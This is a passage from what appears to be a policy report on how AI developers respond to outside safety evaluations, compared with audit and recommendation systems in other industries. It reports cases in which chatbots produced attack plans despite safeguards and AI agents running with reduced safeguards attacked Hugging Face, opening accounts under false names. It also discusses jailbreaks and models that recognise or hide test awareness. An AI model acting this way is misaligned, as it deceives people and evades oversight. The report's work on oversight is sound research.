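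GAO tested each platform only once, so its result is not a failure rate. Four successes in four attempts are still informative, because if the chance of success had been the same on every platform and below 47%, all four attempts would have succeeded less than 5% of the time. This applies to patient investigators with a working day or more to spend, and a casual user's chance could be much lower.

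GAO tested the models with their protections on, but all four companies told it that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, added that it applies different moderation rules to paid American accounts, which GAO had used. The different rules explain the result but don't excuse it, because an attacker can also buy a subscription.

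Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) quotes GAO's summary of the companies' position, which is that they will generally continue to improve safety. That statement would be too general to meet the Belfer definition of a response. Out of caution, GAO withheld the details and did not reveal which platform had produced which plan, so outsiders can't match any later repair to a particular weakness. The companies could get the findings from GAO on request and may well have used them.

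### When the tested version isn't the one on sale

When a company points out that safeguards were disabled, it addresses only whether a customer could reproduce the result today, and a customer may well be unable to. Wijk and colleagues thought that cyber classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions in the Hugging Face attack, though they did not test this. It is less clear that a filter built to detect hacking would flag an agent for opening accounts under false names and pleading with a maintainer.

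People also use the configuration, even if nobody can buy it. OpenAI was running its own agents with reduced safeguards when they attacked Hugging Face, and AISI warns of harm from agents in internal research or with privileged access. A proportionate response would start with those users. Anyone who runs a model without its filters should restrict its network access and monitor it in real time. The developer could make both a condition of supplying that version.

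The developer could then test its own defence by repeating the exercise on a simulated internet with the normal safeguards on. If Mythos 5's true rate of misbehaviour was 21%, as in AISI's runs, 13 consecutive clean runs would show with 95% confidence that the safeguards had lowered it. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely misbehaved, so it would need 104 clean runs. Both numbers are rough because AISI's agents influenced one another, but neither is large for a frontier developer. If the behaviour persisted with the safeguards on, the company would have to change the model or the product.

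Changing the model based on AISI's test alone is harder to justify, because some of the prompts were faulty and one agent took most of the actions. The runs with correct instructions deserve closer study first, and AISI is investigating them with both companies.

A company could also respond by making such tests harder to run. OpenAI's review covers how it assesses requests for internet access and lowered safeguards. Its stated goal is to preserve the value of rigorous independent evaluation, and stricter containment rules would serve that. But refusing more of these requests would reduce adverse findings without making any model safer.

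## Experiments and before-and-after studies of audits

Anthropic might have retrained the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 even if Apollo Research had never tested it. The Belfer study can't show whether companies would have made such changes without outside testing, and it would miss cases where testing made companies more careful but no document mentioned it. To learn the effects of scrutiny, researchers need to compare companies that faced it with similar ones that didn't. Little research on AI does this, so most of the useful evidence comes from factories and other workplaces.

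### Face-analysis software after a public audit

In May 2017, the Gender Shades audit tested how accurately software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) identified people's gender from photographs. All three products did worst on women with darker skin. The auditors sent the companies their paper in December and published the results, with the companies' names, in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested the products in August 2018 and also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. The table gives the gap in error rates, in percentage points, between the groups each product handled worst and best.

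| Product | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 | Did the company mention the audit when it updated the product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | Yes |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 | Yes |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 | Apparently not in English |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 | – |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 | – |

Raji and Buolamwini suggest that publicly naming several competitors at once put pressure on each of them to improve, because none wanted to be the only one that hadn't. The unnamed companies' results in 2018 were much like the named companies' results before the audit, which fits that explanation.

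This is weak evidence, though, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, and they might have improved just as much from a worse starting point. Raji and Buolamwini also didn't choose the two companies at random. They picked Kairos because it had engaged publicly with the audit, so it had been exposed to the publicity too, and Amazon because it was promoting its software to police.

The companies may also have fixed only what the audit tested. The auditors had not given them the test photographs, but the published paper contained enough detail to reconstruct the set. In 2019, NIST tested 189 algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces.

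The retest is useful for judging the Belfer method. IBM updated its product in 66 days, compared with about 190 for the other two companies, and credited the audit. It reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but it had counted only the answers to which its software assigned more than 99% confidence. The retest found an error rate of 17%. A search for credited repairs would have included IBM and probably missed Face++, which ended up with a much smaller gap than IBM.

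These products are now eight years old. Fixing them made them more accurate overall, which customers presumably liked, whereas a stricter safeguard on a language model can annoy customers by blocking legitimate requests. No one seems to have published a repeat of the study that compares named and unnamed developers of language models.

### Paying pollution auditors differently in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that might pollute heavily must hire an auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) says that before 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common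 type of factory, cost around 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for a random half of 473 plants. For two years, those plants had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, whatever the auditor reported. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the rechecks more closely earned more. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

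This tested auditor independence, combined with checks on the auditors' work. It might have had two effects that are easy to confuse. If auditors became more honest, reported pollution would rise. If the plants became cleaner, it would fall. Write a reported reading as

R = P + M

where P is the plant's actual pollution and M is the auditor's misreporting, which is negative when the auditor reports too little. A change in R alone can't tell a researcher what happened to P or M, so the team measured them separately:

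1. They compared the auditors' reports from the two groups. Reported pollution was 0.10 standard deviations higher under the new system. (A standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary. For one water pollutant, 0.13 of a standard deviation was about 27 milligrams per litre, nearly as much as the legal limit of 30.)
2. Near the end of the second year, they had the colleges recheck plants in both groups, usually soon after the auditor's visit. Subtracting the recheck from the auditor's reading removes P and leaves M. Auditors under the old system reported 0.30 standard deviations too little, and the new system removed 0.21 of that, or about 70%.
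3. About six months after the last audits, they surveyed pollution directly, including at plants that had never filed a report. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants under the new system. This is the change in P, and it doesn't depend on anything an auditor wrote.

The three figures don't add up exactly because they come from different dates and samples.

The researchers had to recheck plants under the old system too, to learn how honest auditors would have been without the reform. Auditors in the old system didn't expect these rechecks, and the results of the rechecks didn't affect their pay. Under that system, 29% of readings falsely showed compliance with the legal limit, and the reform cut this by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more violations where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come just from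 replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The experiment shows that the reform as a whole made reports more honest and plants cleaner. There is good reason to infer that plants became cleaner *because* reports became more honest. The dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an accurate report, made nearly all the reductions. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its actions were closure notices or orders to cut off the plant's electricity. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, fewer than 10% were that severe. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, which suggests that plants responded more to the penalties they expected than to the legal standard.

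The pollution result is less certain than the honesty result. It depends partly on a few plants with extremely high readings, and limiting the influence of the top 1% of readings roughly halves the effect. It also uses only about half of the survey's samples, because the other plants were in a separate experiment on inspections. The researchers couldn't separate the effects of the reform's different parts, though reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The two-year experiment may also have been too short for auditors and the people checking them to start colluding.

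### Random workplace inspections

Between 1996 and 2006, California's safety regulator randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator had not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more.

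Levine (2012) explained to a congressional subcommittee why a before-and-after comparison would have misled researchers studying workplace inspections. Inspectors often visit after a serious accident, and injuries usually fall after a bad year whether or not anyone inspects. Inspectors also make companies keep better records, so an inspection can appear to cause injuries that the company would previously have left out. The researchers avoided this record-keeping problem by using insurance claims instead of companies' injury logs. A study of AI companies could make either mistake. A developer may tighten its safeguards after a scandal even without an outside test, and a developer that works closely with evaluators may only be documenting more of its flaws.

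Levine described the design as a randomised trial, the strongest design for such questions, but the US Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its evidence as moderate. The researchers didn't have the list from which the regulator had drawn names, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections but could have differed in other ways.

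The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that used a real lottery to assign inspections and covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, reports that inspections reduced serious injuries by about 4% over four years, based on the analysis the team had specified in advance. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a result at least that large about 7% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong. The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a 9% reduction over five years. Part of the difference is probably that the 4% estimate doesn't correct for workplaces that lost the lottery but were inspected later anyway.

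Both studies looked at inspections backed by penalties, and neither separates the effect of the penalties from that of the inspections. An inspector also tells managers about hazards they may not have noticed, and some would fix those without a fine. Injuries have many causes that no inspector will find, which may be why even a regulator that can issue fines had an effect of only 4 to 9%. Similarly, an AI company could fix every flaw that an outside tester reported and still reduce its overall risk only slightly. The federal study also found that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing better sites to inspect, which may interest AI evaluators who have only a week or two per model.

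### Press releases about safety violations

From 2009, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA) nationwide policy was to issue a press release when an inspection led to fines above $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this threshold to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of punishment. A workplace fined $39,000 was probably about as unsafe as one fined $41,000, and OSHA had inspected and penalised both, but the second was more likely to appear in the local newspaper. OSHA had not announced the threshold, so employers could hardly have aimed to stay just below it.

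Johnson looked mainly at what happened at other workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometres. The calculation in his 2017 draft has two steps. Fines just above the threshold led to 0.45 fewer violations per later inspection at these neighbours. But OSHA didn't follow its rule strictly, and crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. The effect of an actual press release was therefore

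0.45 / 0.26 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations

which is 73% below the average of 2.36. The effect lasted for at least three years. Johnson found no effect at invented thresholds, or on nearby workplaces in other industries, so a coincidence is unlikely.

The paper's best-known claim, that one press release deters as many violations as 210 inspections, is less solid. Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020) explains how Johnson calculated it. In the three years after a press release, OSHA carried out about 311 inspections in the same industry within 31 miles, and violations there fell by about 30%. An earlier study had found that an inspection cuts later violations at the same workplace by 48%. Multiplying 311 by 30/48 gives roughly 200. In the 2017 draft, Johnson counted only neighbours within 5 kilometres and got 40 inspections. Both estimates depend on how far the effect reaches and on the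 earlier study being right.

Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told the magazine that too many things affect safety for anyone to attribute a drop in injuries to a press release. That objection would be fair for a simple before-and-after comparison, but those other influences should be much the same on either side of the threshold.

The evidence is much weaker for the workplace that OSHA named. The 2017 draft found signs of improvement there, but the sample was small and Johnson called the result suggestive. The Belfer study looks for responses only from the company named in a finding. If AI developers behave like these employers, the study could miss the largest effect of publicity, which would be on competitors that read about the finding and checked their own models.

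*Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that publicity led employers to improve only where unions were strong, probably because workers there could use the bad news to demand changes. AI researchers are scarce and well paid, so they may have similar leverage over their employers. But they may have less reason to use it than workers whose own safety is at risk, because jailbreaks mainly endanger people outside the company.

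### Applying this to a few AI companies

The lesson from Gujarat most applicable to AI is to measure the danger separately from the reports about it. If outsiders publish fewer adverse findings next year, models may have become safer, or testers may have lost access or become less willing to report problems. Having a different evaluator retest a sample of models would help distinguish these explanations, much as the colleges' visits did in Gujarat.

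A central fund could also pay AI evaluators. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that some of them get money from the developers they help to evaluate. Assigning evaluators at random would be harder, because few organisations can test whether a model would help to make a biological weapon, while many auditors can measure smoke. Each evaluator also needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor must first get to know the client. Changing who pays wouldn't fix the limits on access and time that Charnock and colleagues describe, which can also cause an independent tester to miss a danger.

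It is less clear that AI companies would respond as the factories did, because the factories that cleaned up faced a real risk of closure. More honest reports might have achieved little without that risk, though the experiment didn't test this.

The small number of companies is a more basic obstacle. The Gujarat study covered 473 plants and the federal inspection study more than 13,000 workplaces, but there are perhaps ten frontier developers. If researchers randomly assigned five to stricter auditing, a change of leadership or an unusually weak model at one company could determine the result. The developers also watch one another closely, so the five without stricter auditing might change their behavior too.

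### Randomising public deadlines

Because there are few AI companies, researchers could randomise findings rather than companies. In his 2022 slides, Johnson describes the ideal version of his study as one in which OSHA would choose at random which violators to publicise. AI evaluators could similarly randomise deadlines.

Suppose several evaluators agree to pool the flaws they find in released models over a year. They report every flaw privately to the developer immediately, as they would now. They then pair flaws in the same developer's models that are similar in type and severity, and toss a coin to decide which flaw in each pair to announce publicly. The announcement names the developer and sets a date, perhaps 90 days away, on which the evaluators will report whether the flaw can still be exploited, but it doesn't describe the attack. After 90 days, a tester who doesn't know which flaws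 had deadlines tries both again.

The main result would be the difference between the two groups in how many flaws still worked. Some flaws would stop working because the developer had replaced the model or found the problem itself, but that should happen about equally often in both groups. Comparing flaws within each company also keeps differences in how careful developers are from distorting the result.

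If developers fix 40% of flaws without a deadline and 60% with one, the test would need about 95 flaws in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total, about 190, is slightly more than the number of significant-risk findings in the Belfer study. If deadlines raised the rate from 30% to 60%, about 40 flaws in each group would be enough. One evaluator probably couldn't supply that many, but several together might, since AISI alone sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports in a few months.

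The flaws without deadlines would also help to interpret the Belfer result. Researchers could count how many of these flaws the developer had fixed, and how many of those fixes it had announced and credited to the tester. Estimating how many of the study's findings companies fixed requires the share of fixes that are announced and credited, which is not yet known.

The experiment would have some practical problems. A developer might move engineers from the unannounced flaws to the announced ones, which would make deadlines look more effective than they are. Or it might fix a whole class of weakness after one announcement, which would hide a real benefit. Testers whose contracts let developers approve publications couldn't take part unless the developers agreed in advance. The evaluators should also leave out the most dangerous flaws, since it would be hard to justify choosing at random how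 hard to press developers to fix them.

An experiment with jailbreaks could improve on the face-analysis study. When the same jailbreak works on six developers' models, the evaluators could tell all six privately, publicly name three at random, and retest all six later. They would then have a result from before the publicity for the unnamed companies, which the face-analysis study lacked for Amazon and Kairos. One jailbreak would provide little evidence, but twenty would give 60 named cases and 60 unnamed ones. If the unnamed developers also improved, the evaluators could check for a Johnson-style effect on competitors by naming no one for some of the jailbreaks, again chosen at random.

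## What regulators in other industries require after an adverse finding

The dirtiest factories in Gujarat probably cut their pollution because the regulator could close them, a power that outside AI evaluators don't have. The Belfer Center study ends by comparing these evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. It concludes that five formal mechanisms from those industries could make AI companies respond more consistently to evaluations: access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up.

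The table describes one American procedure for each industry. Access is the inspector's right to see the plant, the files or the wreckage. Response is the answer the company must give, and remediation is the repair. Verification covers who checks the repair, and follow-up covers what the public learns and what happens if the company refuses to comply.

| Body and type of finding | Access | Response | Remediation | Verification | Follow-up |
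|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food Safety and Inspection Service: noncompliance record | By law, inspectors attend all slaughter and visit processing plants every shift | At once if food may be unsafe; no fixed date for a written answer | Plant must remove the cause and prevent a repeat | The plant's regular inspectors | Quarterly enforcement reports; a plant without inspectors can't sell meat |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA): observations at a drug plant | Legal right to enter at reasonable times | Voluntary; the FDA considers replies sent within 15 business days | Firm must meet manufacturing rules, but the observations order nothing | FDA reads the reply and may reinspect | Public warning letters; court action, blocked imports or approvals |
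| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC): inspection finding | A condition of the plant's licence; some inspectors work on site | Usually 20 to 30 days after a formal notice of violation; no letter for most minor findings | Plant must return to compliance | On-site inspectors, with extra inspections for serious findings | Most reports public; fines, orders or shutdown |
| National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB): safety recommendation | Legal power to enter accident sites and examine records | 90 days, binding only on the Secretary of Transportation | None required | NTSB judges the documents it receives | Public replies and reports to Congress; no penalty |
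| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB): inspection of an audit firm | Firms must open their audit files, every year or every three years | At least 30 days to comment on a draft report | 12 months to fix weaknesses in quality control | PCAOB reviews the firm's evidence | Unfixed criticisms become public; fines or loss of registration |

All five bodies have access by statute, whereas most AI evaluators rely on a contract or use the public product. The duties to respond to an adverse finding are weaker than one might expect.

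### Why companies answer

At the end of a drug inspection, FDA investigators list their concerns on a form called a 483. The form is not a final ruling that the firm broke the law, and the firm doesn't have to reply. But a reply within 15 business days can influence whether the FDA sends a warning letter, which customers and investors can read. The FDA can also hold up approval of drugs made at the plant. Voluntary replies work here because a firm can lose money by ignoring the form.

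The NRC has a better method than most regulators for keeping its response proportionate to a finding, which the Belfer researchers had to judge case by case. It grades findings at nuclear plants by colour, from green (very low safety significance) through white and yellow to red. For most green findings, the operator logs the problem in the plant's own repair system and inspectors later check a sample. A white finding leads to an extra inspection of whether the operator understood the cause. The grading relies partly on models of how much a fault raises the chance of damage to the reactor core, and AI evaluators have nothing comparable for jailbreaks. The details may change, since a presidential order of May 2025 told the NRC to make this process less burdensome.

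The PCAOB inspects the firms that audit public companies, so its closest AI equivalent would inspect evaluators, not developers. Brundage and colleagues propose such an "auditor of auditors", with the power to withdraw an evaluator's accreditation. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would assign accredited auditors to developers, with industry fees paying for the audits. This resembles the Gujarat reform, except that developers would opt in.

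One PCAOB rule would suit developers as well as evaluators. When inspectors criticise a firm's quality control, the criticism stays secret for 12 months and becomes public only if the firm hasn't dealt with it by then. A similar rule for AI would keep an exploitable weakness private while the developer worked on it, and give the developer a reason to fix it in time. But 12 months is too long for models that companies replace within a year. The rule would also hide successful repairs from the public, so researchers doing a study like Belfer's would see mainly the failures.

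### Recommendations that nobody has to follow

The NTSB is the most useful comparison for AI because it can't order anyone to repair anything. It investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant events on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1974, partly because an accident can reveal faults in the department's own rules.

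Title 49 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation to reply in writing within 90 days to each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The reply must state whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation. It must include a timetable for anything the department adopts and detailed reasons for anything it refuses. The NTSB must put every recommendation and reply in a free public database. For recommendations about airlines, the Secretary must also report to Congress each year on refusals and unfinished work, and explain any missed deadlines.

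Companies have no duty to respond to the NTSB's recommendations, but *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* asks every recipient to reply within 90 days, or 30 if the recommendation is urgent, and to send updates at least once a year. A recipient can propose a different solution. The NTSB decides whether the recipient's action is good enough, mainly from documents the recipient sends. This is a weaker check than retesting a jailbreak, which an AI evaluator could do.

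The NTSB classifies replies in much more detail than the Belfer study could. According to the NTSB's *Status Explanation*, every recommendation starts as "open, await response". The NTSB can then close it as acceptable, as unacceptable, or as unacceptable with no reply received. It can also close a recommendation as "reconsidered" if the recipient was already complying or persuades the NTSB that the proposal wouldn't work. With labels like these, readers could tell which of the 154 findings without a qualifying response had needed no repair.

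When an agency rejects a recommendation from the NTSB, the refusal and the arguments on both sides stay on the public record. In 2019, the NTSB asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to define "aerial work" more narrowly in its regulations, because operators could use the vague term to claim an exemption. The FAA replied that its internal guidance already dealt with the problem and that it would do no more. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* includes a summary of that reply and the NTSB's reasons for rejecting it. Anyone can read both and decide who was right, which is seldom possible when an AI company ignores a finding.

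The annual report also lists 356 "safety actions" in 2025, improvements that followed an investigation without a formal recommendation. For example, after a tram overran its stop in Norristown, Pennsylvania, the operator worked with investigators and cut the approach speed at the ends of its lines from 15 to 5 miles per hour. The NTSB issued only 131 recommendations that year, so a count of replies to recommendations would miss many repairs. The definition is loose enough to include some changes that weren't caused by an investigation. Still, AI evaluators could keep a similar list of repairs they had seen, even if the developer hadn't announced them.

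Companies sometimes make the repairs the NTSB asks for. On 4 September 2022, a DHC-3 seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people aboard. A missing lock ring had let part of the tail's control mechanism unscrew in flight. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, made the ring a single-use part, warned operators about unapproved seals and rewrote its assembly instructions. The NTSB closed its three recommendations on 15 April 2026.

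However, the NTSB had also sent recommendations to the American and Canadian aviation regulators, which can ground an aircraft. A company may follow an NTSB recommendation because it expects a regulator to require the change later. An AI body with the same powers as the NTSB but no regulator to enforce its recommendations might get companies to fix fewer problems.

### From a collision to a closed helicopter route

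On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Early in the investigation, the NTSB found too little separation between helicopters on the Route 4 corridor and aircraft using one of the runways. It completed an urgent report on 7 March, before it had established the full cause.

The NTSB asked the FAA to ban helicopters from the dangerous stretch whenever that runway was in use, and to find another route. It issued the recommendations on 11 March, and the Transportation Secretary accepted them within hours, according to Capital News Service (2025). By 14 March, the FAA had permanently closed the stretch to non-essential helicopters, ALXnow (2025) reported. The FAA made exceptions for urgent missions such as medical flights, which had to be kept a set distance from aeroplanes. The law would have allowed 90 days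 for this exchange, which took three.

The remaining problems have taken much longer. The NTSB adopted its final report, with 50 recommendations, on 27 January 2026 and wrote to the FAA about them on 17 February (NTSB, 2026). Ninety days from that letter ended on 18 May. In a statement on its responses published the next day, the FAA (2026) said that it had already addressed several recommendations and planned to address several more by the end of the year.

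In *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, Homendy (2026) wrote on 27 July that the country was "no closer" to closing many of the serious safety gaps. This is consistent with the FAA's statement, which described what the agency had done rather than what remained. Some of the remaining work depended on Congress, where the House and Senate had not reconciled their competing bills before the August recess, according to AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*. One recommendation would require aircraft to carry equipment that receives other aircraft's positions. In simulations, this equipment could have alerted the pilots 59 seconds before the collision.

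A duty to reply within 90 days seems to work well for a narrow, urgent problem with an obvious fix. For a structural problem, it produces a public list of unfinished work, which is useful but doesn't protect anyone until the work is done. AI companies have also fixed narrow software bugs faster than faults in a model's behaviour.

### How often recipients do what the NTSB asks

The NTSB's best-known figure is that recipients have implemented 82% of its recommendations. The annual report gives this as a share of the more than 13,000 it has closed, and it has issued more than 15,700. As a share of everything issued, the figure is about

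(0.82 × 13,000) / 15,700 ≈ 68%

The rest includes recommendations that recipients may still carry out.

The acceptance rate for NTSB recommendations has hardly changed in decades. *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (NTSB, 2009) gives 80.5% for 1988 and 82.2% for 2008, with no year between them above 82.5%. Annual rates would vary more than this, so the figures are probably cumulative since 1967, in which case a few bad recent years would barely show. In 2025 alone, the NTSB closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, or 90% acceptable. Its website lists 67 and 9 for the same year, or 88%, with no explanation for the difference.

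A better test is to track what happened to the recommendations from a fixed period. *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations* (Roggow, 2025) examined all 187 aviation recommendations from 2015 to 2019. The table shows their status at the end of January 2025, with a rough equivalent for an AI finding.

| NTSB status | Recommendations | Equivalent for an AI finding |
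|---|---|---|
| Closed, acceptable | 80 | Fixed to the evaluator's satisfaction |
| Closed, unacceptable | 29 | Refused, or not fixed in time |
| Closed, reconsidered | 4 | No further repair needed |
| Closed, no longer applicable | 5 | Developer no longer exists |
| Open, acceptable response | 55 | Suitable repair planned |
| Open, unacceptable response | 14 | Still in dispute |

Five to ten years after the NTSB made these 187 recommendations, recipients had satisfied it on 80 (43%). Those 80 were 68% of the recommendations it had closed, well below the usual 82%. But none of the 69 open recommendations was still waiting for a first reply. The NTSB and the recipients had exchanged between 2 and 22 letters about each recommendation, with a median of 7, so there is a record of even the worst disputes.

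Both percentages are far above the 14% of significant-risk findings for which the Belfer researchers found a qualifying company response, but the gap overstates the difference between the industries. The NTSB addresses each recommendation to a particular recipient and specifies what to do, while an AI evaluation often just describes a problem. Also, 131 of Roggow's 187 recommendations went to the FAA, a government agency with a legal duty to reply, and only 22 went to manufacturers or aircraft operators. The sample is therefore a poor guide to how companies behave, but much better evidence that recipients reply when they have a duty to and someone tracks whether they do.

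Even with the replies, the system is slow. Half of the closed recommendations took more than 1,463 days, or about four years, to close, and that excludes those still open. Some of the delay is paperwork. When the NTSB asked the FAA to prohibit open-door passenger flights that used harnesses people couldn't easily release, the FAA did so three days later, but the NTSB took 129 days to close the recommendation. Four years would still be far too long for an AI model, which may be retired after one year.

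### Known failures

Government agencies can also respond to recommendations and then do very little. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) cites a journalism centre's finding that the Federal Railroad Administration had acted on only 5 of 81 NTSB recommendations. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that the NTSB had marked nearly a quarter of its recommendations to the FAA over 25 years as unacceptable or as superseded after another crash. At the end of 2025, 197 recommendations to federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard were still open with unacceptable responses.

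When a recipient doesn't act on a recommendation, the NTSB's main remedy is to repeat it. The agency repeated its recommendation for safety management systems at charter and commuter operators seven times before a 2024 rule satisfied it. According to Progressive Railroading, the NTSB normally expects action within three to five years, and its policy is that it should close the recommendation as unacceptable if that time passes without action. The policy makes exceptions for matters of national importance and for recipients who are making progress.

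Regulators that can compel repairs have also failed, often when checking whether the repairs were made. In 2006, the FDA sent a warning letter to the New England Compounding Center, a pharmacy that mixed its own drugs. In 2008, it wrote that it would check the corrections at a future inspection, but it had not returned by 2012, when contaminated injections from the pharmacy caused a meningitis outbreak that killed more than 60 people. The FDA delayed partly because its legal authority over such pharmacies was in dispute.

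Food inspectors were regularly at a Boar's Head meat plant in Virginia and recorded 69 instances of noncompliance in a year, according to records that CBS News obtained in 2024. The government suspended work at the plant only after a listeria outbreak, which eventually killed ten people. A plant can often resolve a noncompliance record by cleaning up the mess, so a count of responses might have made this plant look quite good. A developer that blocked 69 jailbreaks one at a time, without correcting the weakness they shared, would look good for the same reason.

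Regulators also compromise. In 2001, NRC staff wanted the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of December so that its owner could inspect the reactor for cracks. They drafted a shutdown order but then let the plant run until mid-February. The following month, workers found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

In a more recent example, a panel blew out of a Boeing aircraft flown by Alaska Airlines in January 2024 because the bolts securing it were missing. The NTSB blamed Boeing's failure to make sure that its staff followed the process for removing and refitting parts. It also found that the FAA's audits and enforcement had failed to ensure that Boeing fixed repeated problems with that process. The FAA had both access and the power to compel a repair, so these two mechanisms are not enough unless someone tracks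 each finding until the problem is fixed.

Companies can also game the checks. KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, and staff revised some of the files beforehand. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. AI evaluators face a similar problem when a developer knows which tests they will run.

### Answering without a settled standard

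A food or nuclear inspector can point to the rule a plant has broken, and financial auditors also have rules. NTIA, a US government agency that has studied financial auditing as a model for AI, describes how the securities regulator recognises a private body's accounting standards and how Congress created the PCAOB to handle auditing standards. AI has few comparable rules or institutions. OpenAI described standards for outside evaluations as "emerging" in May 2026, and Brundage and colleagues call standards for working with outside assessors "nascent". Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the science of evaluation and the evaluators' independence.

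There is a good argument against requiring companies to fix whatever an evaluator finds. Suppose a tester reports that a model recognises 52% of its tests as tests. Nobody has established what percentage would be acceptable, or whether training the model to recognise fewer would make it safer. An order to lower the percentage could waste effort or teach the model to hide that it had recognised a test.

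The absence of a broken rule is a weak argument against making AI developers reply to an adverse finding. The law on NTSB recommendations doesn't require the NTSB to show that anyone broke a rule. The NTSB makes many recommendations because a rule was missing or inadequate, and more than half of those Roggow studied concerned management, staffing or regulation. The recipient can argue that a recommendation is wrong, and sometimes the NTSB agrees. An AI developer could likewise reply that a test was unrealistic, as long as it gave reasons other people could examine.

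The duty to reply would still need rules on which findings it covers and what a reply must contain. Few of the 1,120 findings in the Belfer study deserve a reply. Its 179 significant-risk findings would be a reasonable start. That is about 51 a year across all developers, fewer than half the number of recommendations the NTSB issued in 2025. Without a minimum content for replies, a company could meet the duty by writing that it will continue to improve safety, which is how GAO summarised the chatbot companies' position. The transport law prevents this by requiring either a timetable or detailed reasons.

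Standards are most needed for judging whether a repair is good enough, though not in every case. To check a fix for a jailbreak, the tester can run the same attack again and try some variations. For a tendency to deceive, the evaluator and the developer might disagree about what result would count as a repair, and a public exchange of letters might not resolve the disagreement. The NTSB also has an advantage in such arguments because it usually investigates a crash that has already happened. AI evaluators often warn about harm that hasn't happened yet, which developers can more easily dismiss.

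The independence of regulators in other industries might be harder to copy than their paperwork. In a memo, the Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and partly for that reason it proposes private auditors under government supervision. It slightly overstates the problem when it says that AI safety claims rely entirely on tests by companies or by testers they select, since GAO's covert chatbot tests are an exception.

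## What laws and agreements require of AI companies after a finding

An AI company has fewer duties after an adverse finding than the US Secretary of Transportation has after a letter from the NTSB. The European Union's code of practice, the laws of California and New York, and a presidential order all cover outside testing, dangerous incidents or both. None requires a company to tell an outside tester what it did about a finding, though a few could indirectly force it to fix the problem. Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have announced voluntary terms for evaluators who work on their premises.

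To see how these rules differ, suppose a university group finds a jailbreak that gets a released model to give real help with a biological weapon, and emails the developer about it.

### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the large-scale risks those models create. The code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that hasn't signed must show in some other way that it complies. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to fine these developers began on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

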